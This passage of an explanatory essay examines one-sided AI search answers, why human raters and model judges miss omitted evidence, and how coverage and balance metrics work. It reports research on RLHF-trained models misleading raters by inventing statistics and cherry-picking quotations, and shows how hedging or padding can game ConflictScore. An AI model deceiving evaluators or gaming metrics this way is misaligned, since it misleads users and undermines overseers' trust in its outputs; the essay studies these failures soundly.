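A loaded question can also contain a factual claim. One question in the audit was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Answering with a list of reasons would mean accepting the disputed claim that alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. Similarly, "Why does the supplement lower blood pressure?" assumes that it does. The system should address the claim before explaining it, whatever the user's purpose.

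Venkit and colleagues illustrate one-sidedness with two GPT-5 Deep Research reports, one on why we should ban bottled water and one on why we should not. Each report took the side its question suggested. The team calls this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, but a system that was simply following instructions would produce the same reports.

The report against a ban also shows how a one-sided reply can mislead about facts. The *DeepTRACE* preprint (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of the report, in which GPT-5 wrote that bottled water has the lowest environmental footprint of all packaged drinks. The passage on the environment doesn't compare it with tap water, which supporters of a ban usually want people to drink instead. Even a student who had asked for only one side would need that comparison to judge the environmental argument.

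The same passage acknowledges that a ban is meant to reduce plastic waste and that bottled water has a real environmental impact. A strict labeller could count either point as an argument for the other side, and the report would then not be one-sided under DeepTRACE's definition. Yet the team presents it as an example of a one-sided answer. The report mentions the opposing argument mainly to rebut it, and a rule that only checks whether both sides appear handles such cases poorly.

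A better audit would add a neutral version of each question, such as "Should we ban bottled water?" If the answers to the neutral version covered both sides, the wording would explain most of the one-sidedness. If they were also one-sided, the product would have a problem that users couldn't fix by wording their questions more carefully. The audit's debate questions were loaded by design, so its rates don't measure how often people get one-sided answers in ordinary use. Most search terms people wrote in Leung and Urminsky's study were not slanted.

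### Documents that the audits did not examine

DeepTRACE shows which sources a product listed, but not which pages it retrieved and rejected or which it never found. Venkit and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the search or the writing made an answer one-sided. They also can't calculate coverage or balance, which require a fixed evidence pool.

The software downloaded the full text of the listed pages, except for about 15% that were unavailable, and checked whether they supported the answer's statements. It could also have checked whether those pages contained opposing arguments that the answer omitted. That would have tested, on a much larger scale, the participant's complaint that the engine had left out half of what its own sources contained.

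Companies have changed these products since Venkit and colleagues collected the answers, and nobody outside the companies can rerun the old versions, so the percentages are a poor basis for choosing between today's products. But the team has published its questions and evaluation software, so other researchers can run the same audit on current products and add neutral questions.

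## Why people who check an answer miss what it left out

The one-sided supplement answer would get full marks on DeepTRACE's citation measures. Even a careful person who checks the same citations will usually agree, because nothing they have to read mentions the nine failed trials.

### The rater's task

A human rater typically does a support check, which means reading a statement, opening the source it cites and deciding whether the source supports it. All three citations in the supplement answer pass. A second rater would pass them too, and the two raters' perfect agreement would make the rating look reliable. Spending longer on the three papers would reveal the failed trials only if one of the papers discussed them.

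To find the other nine trials, the rater would have to search the literature and decide which results were relevant. The rater would then have 12 papers to read instead of three, and couldn't be sure the search was complete. Developers therefore have practical reasons to ask raters only to compare each claim with its source. WebGPT's raters, for example, agreed with one another more often when that was all they had to do.

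Checking only the citations can even favour the one-sided answer. Suppose a rater wrongly rejects 5% of good citations, and an answer passes only if all its citations do. An answer that cites only the three favourable trials passes 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time, while one that accurately cites all 12 passes 0.95¹² ≈ 54% of the time. Scoring the share of citations that pass would remove this disadvantage, but both answers would then average 95%, with no credit for including the other nine trials.

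Some raters will happen to know about the failed trials, but expertise is an unreliable safeguard. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study often misjudged claims in their own fields when they worked alone.

### Hearing one side of a court case

A rater who can't see the missing evidence might still allow for it by trusting a one-sided case less. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested whether people do this when they know they have heard only one side.

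In their study, 137 students read about six legal disputes. Some read a neutral summary and one side's arguments. Others, the "jurors", read both sides' arguments and voted. Everyone then predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The researchers repeatedly told the one-sided readers that the jurors had seen both sides. They also made the missing arguments easy to guess, since neither side's arguments added facts to the summary.

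In a later experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver four-minute closing speeches for two of the cases. The table shows the average predictions in both experiments.

| Format | Plaintiff's side only | Both sides | Defendant's side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written arguments, six cases | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Filmed speeches, two cases | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

In each experiment, people who had heard one side leaned towards it and were slightly more confident than people who had heard both. When asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, one-sided readers gave ranges 10.4 votes wide on average, compared with 11.1 for the jurors. The difference was similar for the films (7.9 and 8.6). People who had heard only one side should have given wider ranges, because they had more to be unsure about.

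The lean was largest in disputes where both sides had strong, equally persuasive arguments. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only six cases. If it holds more widely, one-sided answers will mislead people most on questions where the evidence is mixed.

Brenner and colleagues also found a way to reduce the lean. They gave 149 other students one side of each of two cases, and had half of them rate whether the unseen arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read before making their predictions. Predictions from people who had read opposite sides differed by 7.1 votes without this step and by 2.7 with it. On average, the students rated the unseen side almost equal, so most of them didn't consider it weak. They apparently hadn't thought about it until someone asked.

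### Numbers that people don't see

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied the same failure with numbers, so that every task had a correct answer. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew these rules and had to pass a quiz on them.

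In one task, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Someone who forgot the missing numbers would average the visible ones and answer 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group that saw a 70 in place of each missing number, the median was 110.

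Participants differed in how they handled the missing numbers, although a median of 120 might suggest that everyone corrected halfway. Of 224 participants in three versions of the experiment, about a third mostly gave approximately correct answers. Another 51 (23%) mostly answered as though the missing numbers didn't exist. The rest fit neither group, and many of them were inconsistent from one task to the next.

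Practice didn't help. One group did six extra tasks first and learned the true average after each round, but ignored the missing numbers as much as people who got no feedback. A reminder on the screen cut the error by about half.

Enke's other experiments suggest that many people didn't think of the missing numbers, rather than that they struggled to correct for them. In one, the computer hid numbers at random, so there was no slant to correct, and a similar share of participants still averaged only the numbers they could see. In another, some participants got numbers that were harder to average, such as 150, 104, 148 and 114 instead of four 130s. They ignored the missing numbers more, even though every missing number in the tasks compared was a 70. The harder arithmetic seems to have taken attention away from the missing numbers. Checking figures in three trial reports could have the same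 effect on a rater, though Enke didn't test anything like that.

### Readers who feel they know enough

People often don't notice that they lack the information to judge, so raters may not compensate by saying so. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 adults read about a school with too little water. According to Fortune, one group read only reasons to merge with another school, a second read only reasons to stay separate, and a third read all the arguments.

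Gehlbach and colleagues found that people who read only half the arguments assumed they had about as much of the relevant information as people who read all of them, and felt just as competent to decide. Their decisions depended heavily on which half they had read, and they expected most other people to agree with them. In the news report *Think Your Opinion Must Be Right?*, Fletcher says the half-informed groups were more confident in their decisions than the fully informed one. According to the same report, many people were willing to change their minds once they had read the other side.

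Asking raters how sure they are is therefore unlikely to reveal which answers are one-sided. Brenner and colleagues' results suggest the same. In their last experiment, 60% of the students they asked said they would feel more confident after seeing both sides, but people who saw both sides in the earlier experiments were less confident.

### What carries over to rating AI answers

None of these participants rated an AI answer, so any conclusion about raters is an inference. Raters probably know less about what is missing. Brenner's participants knew there was another side, and Enke's knew exactly how many numbers were missing and why, but a rater looking at three favourable trials usually doesn't know whether there are any others. But developers can train raters, and a rater with medical experience may suspect that three successes are not the whole record.

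The economists' argument that sceptical buyers can force a seller to disclose everything requires buyers to treat silence as bad news, but Brenner's participants made too little allowance even for arguments they knew existed. However, the researchers had withheld those arguments, and people may be more suspicious of a seller, who has a stake in the outcome.

Reminding raters about missing evidence seems worth trying, since it cut the error by half or more in two different experiments. But Brenner's students could work out the other side's arguments from the summary, and Enke's could calculate the likely missing numbers. A rater can't work out how many supplement trials have failed just by thinking about it. Marking down every answer with three favourable citations would also be unfair to an answer that cited the only three trials ever run. The reminder would be useful mainly if it led the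 rater to search for other trials.

### Raters with the whole text in front of them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence, because its participants did judge AI answers. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the kind of training described earlier, a model learns to write answers that people rate highly. The team tested whether this training also makes wrong answers harder to spot.

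They used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, and gave each question one right answer and one tempting wrong one. A small model, Llama-2-7B, picked an answer and wrote an argument for it. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning, using either a reward model (software that predicts human ratings) based on judgements of similar arguments or a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

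Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. They could see the passage throughout but had only three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so a rater reading 250 words a minute could read about a fifth of one in that time.

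The team also ran a programming test, in which ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The table shows how often raters were wrong overall, and how often they accepted an answer or program that was wrong.

| Task and training | Errors before | Errors after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewards from similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
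| Reading, general rewards | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had become barely more accurate, but raters approved their work more often. After the first kind of training, raters did worse than chance on the reading task. Error rates rose for 71% of raters after the first kind of training and 76% after the second, so the effect wasn't due to a few gullible people. Raters used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they weren't trying less hard either.

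Wen and colleagues read the arguments to find out why they were persuasive, and found that some contained invented evidence. In one, the model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater replied that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The rater would have discovered that the figures were invented by looking for them in the passage.

Other arguments selected fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. One question was whether characters called the Belphins were robots or an alien race. Both versions of the model wrongly chose aliens. The untrained model's quotations didn't convince the rater, who pointed out that they didn't rule out robots. The trained model's selection convinced the rater, who concluded that it "provides the evidence needed". Wen and colleagues say that such fragments were a challenge even for raters who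 tried to check the evidence against the passage.

Of these results, this one is the most similar to the supplement answer, though the reading task was easier in one way: the evidence against the wrong answer was on the rater's screen, while the supplement answer never mentioned the nine papers that contradicted it. The team give examples of cherry-picking but don't count how often it happened. They also found that the trained model misled raters with more consistent arguments and subtle errors about cause and effect, so we can't attribute the 24-point rise in accepted wrong answers to selective quotation.

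The time limit probably matters a lot. The "right" answers came from groups of three to five people who read the passages without a limit, so the questions were answerable. We don't know how much of the problem would remain if raters had 15 minutes, but they still couldn't find evidence that wasn't in the passage.

In the programming test, as with the supplement answer, raters could miss problems that their checks didn't cover. They tended to write a few simple tests for each program, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the official set. One incorrect program from the trained model passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

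### Problems with the training experiment

The claim that ordinary training caused the change is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two serious problems in the reading experiment, which meant the model could learn only to sound right. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't tell which answer was right. The software also cut the passages so short during training that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model being trained couldn't have worked out the answer either.

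Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with general rewards. With roughly the original setup, the reward again rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so training now mostly taught the model to answer correctly.

They also tried the newer setup with the shortened passages and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline depended partly on the older model or other details. Because they removed the passages from both models together, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model's access to the source.

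The critics didn't repeat the human-rater study, the version with rewards from similar arguments, or the full programming experiment. They dispute only that this experiment shows how often models mislead people in normal training, not that training on human approval gives models an incentive to do so. The original team replied that they had deliberately limited the raters' information, because real raters can't read every long source either.

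The experiment is poor evidence about training in general, because a company training a model to answer questions about a supplied document would be foolish to hide the document from the reward model. But it may be a fair warning about training with evaluators who can't see the omitted evidence. When a question covers a whole literature, an evaluator who sees only the answer and its citations is in much the same position as the experiment's reward model, which couldn't see the document. GopherCite's reward model, for example, received only the quotation that the system had chosen.

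The human results also hold in a limited form. Raters who had the passage in front of them accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, whatever made its arguments persuasive. The model was small and is now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. A newer model would make fewer mistakes on these questions, but its remaining mistakes might be more or less convincing than the older model's.

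### Would an opponent help?

The WebGPT and GopherCite papers both suggest having a second model look for evidence against an answer. In debate, the usual form of this idea, two models read the same text and argue for different answers, quoting passages to a judge who hasn't read it. Researchers can compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer unopposed.

Experiments with debate on reading tasks have had mixed results. Among the studies that Wen and colleagues cite, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate did help people supervise unreliable experts, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. Wen and colleagues caution that most work on helping raters, including work on debate, hasn't tested subtle, misleading errors.

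An opponent should be good at countering selective quotation from a shared text. In the Belphin example, it could quote the passage showing that the Belphins were robots, so the rater wouldn't have to find it in three minutes. It would also give people the other side in full. In Gehlbach and colleagues' study, that did more than a reminder could for readers who were willing to change their minds.

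The supplement question is harder because no single text contains all the evidence, so the opponent has to find the failed trials. If both debaters use the same search tool and it ranks those trials below the cut-off, neither will see them. The judge may then trust the answer more because it seems to have survived a challenge.

Even a well-informed opponent can leave the judge with the wrong impression. If there were 12 trials and each debater can quote three, the judge sees three against three whether nine trials failed or nine succeeded. The opponent needs to be able to say how many trials there were on each side, and the judge needs a way to check that count, such as a complete list or a systematic review.

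Two debaters may also both leave out something that helps neither of them. If one argues that the supplement works and the other that it doesn't, neither gains by pointing out that the trials used doses too different to support any conclusion. It might help to add a third debater assigned to argue that the evidence is inconclusive, or to let the judge question both debaters. The reading experiments can't show which would work better, because each of their questions had one right answer.

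### Model judges

Developers increasingly use language models as evaluators. A model can process 5,000 tokens in seconds and check hundreds of citations without getting tired, which is more than a person can do in three minutes. But if its prompt contains only the answer and the cited papers, it has no more access to the nine failed trials than a human rater does. It might have information about them from its training, but a developer can't count on that, especially for recent or obscure trials.

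The reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment was a model judge that was given only one side's argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran that setup, the trained model's scores rose steadily, but it did not become more accurate. The model was old and its training had other problems, so the result shows only that such a judge can fail badly.

Even a judge that has the full record may not notice an omission. Fox and colleagues' judges had the complete transcript of each medical consultation, yet they did little better than chance at picking out the note with a missing fact. Like Enke's participants, a model can attend to what is on the page and overlook what is absent. The resemblance may be superficial, since the experiments don't show that the causes are the same.

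Judges may do better when asked directly about what is missing. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each passage, along with the question and the two answers, and asked whether the shortened version still contained enough information to answer. By this estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples did not. The researchers were using GPT-4o to inspect their data, not testing how well models detect omissions. But GPT-4o had the complete text and a question about the difference, and a rater of the supplement answer has neither.

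A judge could assess the supplement answer in a similar way if it had a list of all 12 trials and had to mark whether the answer reported each trial's result. It would then make 12 simple comparisons instead of searching for something absent. This would work equally well for human raters, but in both cases someone would have to compile the list first.

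## How coverage and balance are measured

Anyone rating the supplement answer with a list of all 12 trials can count the ones it left out. Several research groups have built scoring methods on such lists. The methods differ in what they list and how they calculate a score from it, and the one-sided answer scores badly on some and perfectly on others.

### Five choices behind a score

Before scoring an answer, a researcher has to define the claim precisely. "The supplement lowers blood pressure" omits the size of the effect and the population, so a trial that found a fall of 0.5 mmHg could count for or against it. It is safer to take the claim from the user's question than from the answer, because a carefully worded answer may contain nothing that evidence could contradict.

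The researcher then chooses the evidence pool and labels each document in it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Trials that found no effect are the hardest to label, because only the precise ones clearly contradict the claim.

Studies that aren't equally good also need weights. Meta-analyses often weight each study by one divided by the square of its standard error, so a trial with half the standard error counts four times as much. If the three favourable trials had standard errors of 2 mmHg and the nine failures had standard errors of 1 mmHg, the failures would carry 92% of the weight instead of 75%. If the standard errors were reversed, the favourable trials would carry most of the weight (57%).

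The last choice is the formula for the score. Many published measures calculate it directly from the labels without weighting the documents, so every document counts equally.

### Where the evidence pool comes from

| Evidence pool | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the system retrieved | Cheap, and tests the writing separately from the search | Leaves out whatever the search missed |
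| Studies listed in a systematic review | Experts searched for the studies and judged their quality | Exists for few questions, and omits newer trials |
| A collected set of perspectives | Works for questions that trials can't settle | Rarely shows how well the evidence supports each perspective |

Using two pools together can show whether evidence was lost in the search or in the writing. Suppose a systematic review lists all 12 trials of a treatment, three favourable and nine failed. A system retrieves the three favourable trials and one failed trial, and its answer reports only the favourable ones. The search missed eight failed trials, and the answer left out the ninth. A researcher who used only the retrieved documents as the pool would find just one of these nine omissions.

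### Recall of key findings

The most common measure for long answers counts "nuggets", short facts that a good answer should contain. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this the standard way to measure the relevance of long answers. Human assessors at TREC introduced it in 2003. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe an automated version for TREC's 2024 evaluation. GPT-4o read the relevant passages for each question, wrote up to 30 nuggets, marked each one "vital" or "okay", and kept at most 20. It then checked which nuggets appeared in each system's answer. The main score was

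nugget recall = vital nuggets the answer fully states / all vital nuggets

The supplement answer's score depends on how GPT-4o divides the evidence into nuggets. If every trial gets its own nugget, the answer scores 3/12, or 25%. But GPT-4o had instructions to avoid redundant information, so it might merge the nine failures into one nugget and the three successes into another, and the answer would score 50%. If the list had four nuggets about details of the favourable trials and one about the failures, the answer could score 80%.

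*DRBench Pro* (2026) tries to address the problem that two reports can satisfy the same number of criteria and still have very different gaps. It arranges the criteria in a tree, with a branch for each direction of research. One score measures how many branches a report covers, another measures how deeply it covers each one, and a low score on either reduces the total. A report that described the favourable trials in full but omitted the failed ones would lose marks if the tree had a branch for the failed trials.

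### Coverage of perspectives

For debatable questions, researchers can list perspectives instead of findings. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) does this for retrievers with a test called BERDS. The test has 3,208 questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, taken from survey and debate sources. The questions have an average of 2.3 perspectives each. A retriever's top five passages score 1 if they include every perspective and 0 otherwise.

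The best combination of retriever and collection succeeded on only 39.5% of questions. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from several retrievers, the pooled passages contained every perspective for 89% of questions using a large snapshot of the web, and for 63% using Wikipedia. The web collection therefore held most of the missing perspectives, but the retrievers hadn't ranked them in the top five.

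When the top five passages covered only one side, that side usually agreed with the question, whichever retriever Chen and Choi used. This is some evidence that retrievers rank agreeing passages higher. But Chen and Choi didn't equalize the number of passages on each side, so the collections may have contained more supporting ones.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, scored answers by whether people with different opinions felt represented. They had 1,208 Americans write their views on a few of 60 questions, vote on one another's statements and rate answers from eight models. Software grouped people who voted alike. An answer counted as covering a group if the group's members rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average for representing their perspective. On average, the models covered 39% of the groups.

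The team also calculated a version that weights each group by its size. On gun control, for example, the software found six groups. An answer that represented only two of them, the largest with about 61% of participants and another with about 5%, would score 2/6 = 0.33 without weights and about 0.66 with them. Neither version measures the strength of the evidence. If most people wrongly believed that the supplement worked, the weighted score would favour an answer that agreed with them.

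*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that this scoring often favours answers that take one stance over answers that present several. In an invented example, an answer that describes three groups' views equally might be rated 3 by each group, which would count as covering none of them and score 0. An answer that argues for one group's view might be rated 5 by that group and score 1/3.

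*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* uses a related measure based on claims from public discussions instead of ratings. The paper found that models covered fewer viewpoints when a user had revealed a belief.

### Distance between the answer's mix and the pool's

Coverage doesn't show whether an answer gives each side the right share. To measure balance, a researcher can compare the shares in the answer with those in the pool. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe two common formulas. The simpler one is total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the shares and halves the result. The supplement pool is 25% favourable and 75% unfavourable, while the one-sided answer is 100% favourable, so the distance is

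½ × (|1 − 0.25| + |0 − 0.75|) = 0.75

An answer that reported three trials on each side would have a distance of 0.25. One that reported one favourable trial and three failures would have a distance of 0, although it covered only a third of the trials. The other formula, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each mix with the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1 and gives about 0.55 for the one-sided answer and 0.05 for the answer with three trials on each side.

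An answer can omit something serious and still have a small distance, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. If 11 trials of a drug found it safe and one large trial found that it caused strokes, an answer that left out the large trial would have a total variation distance of 0.08. Researchers therefore need to report coverage as well. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) measured coverage in AI-written book reviews. In the best set-up, Gemini 2.5's reviews covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but coverage was considerably lower when the study counted perspectives on those topics. Similarly, an answer can discuss blood pressure without reporting that most trials found no reduction.

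It is also unclear how researchers should measure an answer's mix of evidence. An answer could describe the favourable trials in five sentences, then say in one sentence that nine others had failed. Counting sentences would make it look slanted, but a careful reader would probably get the right message. Researchers can instead compare conclusions. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) tested whether the direction of a summary matched the combined direction of its inputs, using film reviews and medical trials. In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), annotators rated how strongly a model's summary and a reference summary each suggested that a treatment worked. Comparing conclusions is closer to what matters to a reader, but it doesn't show which trials are missing.

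### How ConflictScore works

The measures described so far need a list of findings or perspectives, or a known mix. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) instead look for disagreement among the documents that a system supplied to its generator. A language model splits the answer into claims and then, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

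The team calculates two scores, and lower is better for both. One is the share of claims in conflict. The other starts with a ratio for each claim, where D⁺ is the number of supporting documents and D⁻ the number of contradicting ones:

ratio = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

The answer's score is the average ratio over its claims.

Many older measures, such as FActScore, count a claim as supported if any document backs it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, at least one document supported each of an answer's six claims, so FActScore would give the answer a perfect 1.0. But other documents contradicted four of the claims, so ConflictScore puts the share of claims in conflict at 0.67 and the average ratio at 0.38.

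To encourage models to acknowledge disagreement, the team counts a document that supports only part of a claim as supporting the claim. If an answer says that most people should get vaccinated but some people with severe allergies shouldn't, a page recommending vaccination and a page about allergies both count as support.

The two scores can differ sharply. If every retrieved document contradicts a claim, the claim doesn't count as in conflict, because no document supports it. The share in conflict is then 0, a perfect score, while the ratio is 1, the worst score. Anyone using only the share in conflict would therefore miss the most obvious errors.

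### Accuracy on ConflictBench

Liu and colleagues tested the labelling on ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims and their documents, which they assembled from five existing datasets. The task was to decide whether a claim's documents conflicted. The table shows the method's accuracy with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Dataset | Source of the conflict | Claims | Right when there was a conflict | Right when there was none |
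|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraQA | Passages edited to state something false | 798 | 90.6% | 100% |
| MacNoise-NQ | Passages rewritten with a wrong answer | 199 | 88.3% | 96.2% |
| MacNoise-TQA | The same, from another question set | 211 | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| AmbigDocs | Different things that share a name | 651 | 84.2% | 100% |
| ConflictingQA | Web pages on disputed questions | 434 | 93.5% | 83.5% |
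| All | | 2,293 | 90.1% | 97.7% |

Overall accuracy was 93.5%, and two other models came within a percentage point. But many of the cases without a conflict were easy. In AmbigDocs, for example, each had one supporting document and two random documents about other subjects. ConflictingQA, which Wan and colleagues built from real web pages, most resembles an ordinary search. The method wrongly reported a conflict there for about 13 of the 79 claims that had none, and for about 23 when it used Claude Haiku 4.5.

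The team also examined 50 of the roughly 150 errors. In 28 of them, the dataset's own label was wrong or out of date. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves, such as a page that said cats may be able to read human emotions, then concluded that there was no scientific evidence they could read our thoughts or emotions. Six were mistakes in reasoning, and five came from confusing things with similar names. The true accuracy may therefore be higher than 93.5%, though the team didn't check whether any answers scored as correct had matched wrong labels.

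### Asking models to be balanced

Liu and colleagues then used ConflictScore to compare three prompts. They gave three models conflicting documents on 100 subjects and asked for three-paragraph reports. One prompt didn't mention disagreement, another told the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and the third gave detailed rules for hedging, attributing statements and noting conflicts. The table shows the average share of claims in conflict.

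| Model | Plain request | Told to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

No instruction changed the share by as much as two percentage points, and with 100 reports per prompt, differences this small could be due to chance. The average ratio also changed little, staying between 0.14 and 0.19.

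This seems to conflict with Cattan and colleagues' finding that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled contested questions properly about twice as often when it first had to classify the disagreement. The measures may explain part of the difference, because Cattan and colleagues judged whole answers, while ConflictScore judges one claim at a time. If a report says that one source found a benefit and another found none, the software may split this into two claims, each taking one side. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the detailed rules didn't help. The low gains are therefore weak evidence that the models ignored the instructions. The models were also small, and larger ones may respond differently.

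Specific feedback improved accuracy more than a general instruction did. When the team showed four models the conflicts behind their answers to TruthfulQA questions and had them answer again, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. A general instruction to watch for conflicts raised it by 0.3 to 1.9 points.

### The same answer with three different scores

Suppose the answer is simply "The supplement lowers blood pressure", and the labeller correctly marks the nine failed trials as contradicting it. The rows below differ only in which documents the system retrieved.

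| Trials retrieved | D⁺ | D⁻ | Ratio | Failed trials the answer covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 0 of 9 |
| Three favourable, one failed | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 of 9 |
| Three favourable | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 9 |

The worst search gets a perfect score because ConflictScore can't detect evidence that the retriever missed. The score is still useful in the first two rows, where it shows that the generator left out contrary evidence it was given. But a developer who used it to compare search systems would pick the one that found no failed trials. Using a fixed pool of evidence from a systematic review would prevent this, since the ratio would then be 0.75 in every row.

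The ratio also depends on how the labeller treats null results. If the labeller marked all nine failures as irrelevant because they reported "no significant difference", the ratio would be 0 even if all 12 trials were retrieved.

### Good scores for bad answers

A model can get a perfect ratio by hedging. The table compares four answers, assuming that the system has retrieved all 12 trials and that the software keeps each answer as a single claim.

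| Answer | ConflictScore ratio | Total variation distance from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| "It lowers blood pressure" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "It lowered blood pressure in some trials but not in others" | 0 | 0.25 if readers assume an even split |
| "It lowered blood pressure in three of 12 trials but not in the other nine" | 0 | 0 |
| "It lowered blood pressure in nine of 12 trials but not in the other three" | 0 | 0.50 |

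Every trial supports part of each of the last three answers, so all three get a perfect ratio, even though one is vague and another is false. The software compares the claim with one document at a time, and no single trial report can show how many trials succeeded. If the software split the accurate third answer into two claims, that answer could score lower than the vague one. The claim about three successes might get a ratio of 0.75 and the claim about nine failures 0.25, for an average of 0.5.

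Padding an answer with undisputed claims also improves its score. If the answer "It lowers blood pressure" also made four claims that nobody disputes, such as that high blood pressure is common, its average ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.15.

Coverage scores instead favor long lists. Wu and Bodhwani recommend pairing coverage with validity, the share of an answer's perspectives that belong in the reference set. An answer with all 12 trial results and 12 irrelevant or invented ones would have 100% coverage and 50% validity. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which uses a version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' measure, also warns that longer texts could inflate coverage. TREC limited answers to 400 words, so padding takes space from relevant material. Neither validity scores nor word limits stop a model from putting the failed trials at the end of a long answer, where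 few readers will notice them.

Counting documents equally causes a different problem. If publicity turned the three favourable trials into 15 pages, as in the earlier example, the ratio for the unhedged claim would drop from 0.75 to 9/24 (about 0.38) with no new trial. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ConflictScore treats a conspiracy website and an authoritative reference alike. In one of their tests, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After the feedback, it switched to the wrong answer because several documents said chewing was illegal. Having a model rate the documents' trustworthiness beforehand raised one model's accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

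Developers can also build the scoring method into the system under test. Crucible, the report writer presented in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets*, compiles its own list of nuggets and uses it to guide search and writing. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) warns of circular results in an evaluation where ten systems used Crucible. If the scorer and the system compile their lists the same way, both may leave out the failed trials, and the system will score highly for covering everything on a one-sided list. *DoGMaTiQ* reduces this risk by using a different family of models and tying each nugget to source documents.

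### Agreement with human judgement

Nugget scores have the best validation against trained assessors. Pradeep and colleagues compared their automatic scores with those of assessors at NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, on 56 questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings of systems are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.89 when the assessors had edited the model's list of nuggets and 0.73 when they had written their own. On single questions, it averaged only 0.36 to 0.54. The automatic score is therefore useful for judging which system is better overall but unreliable for deciding whether a particular answer left out something important.

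Agreement was higher when people helped write the list. When assessors had edited the nuggets and the model only checked each answer against them, the average tau on single questions was 0.66, compared with 0.49 when the model also wrote the list. Editing a list took about an hour per question, and writing one from scratch took about two and a half hours.

The evidence for perspective labels is weaker. Two annotators in Chen and Choi's study agreed only moderately on whether a passage contained a perspective (kappa 0.56). Their automatic judge matched the human labels 87.6% of the time, but only 16.8% of the labels were positive, so labeling everything negative would have matched 83.2%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' automatic ratings ranked models much as people's ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This shows that software can predict whether people feel represented, which is different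 from whether an answer reflects the evidence.

Asking people whether an answer seems neutral is a poor way to measure coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models and found that the ones covering more viewpoints tended to seem more politically slanted to people in an earlier study (a correlation of −0.41, which could be chance with so few models). A bland answer may seem neutral because it omits every minority view.

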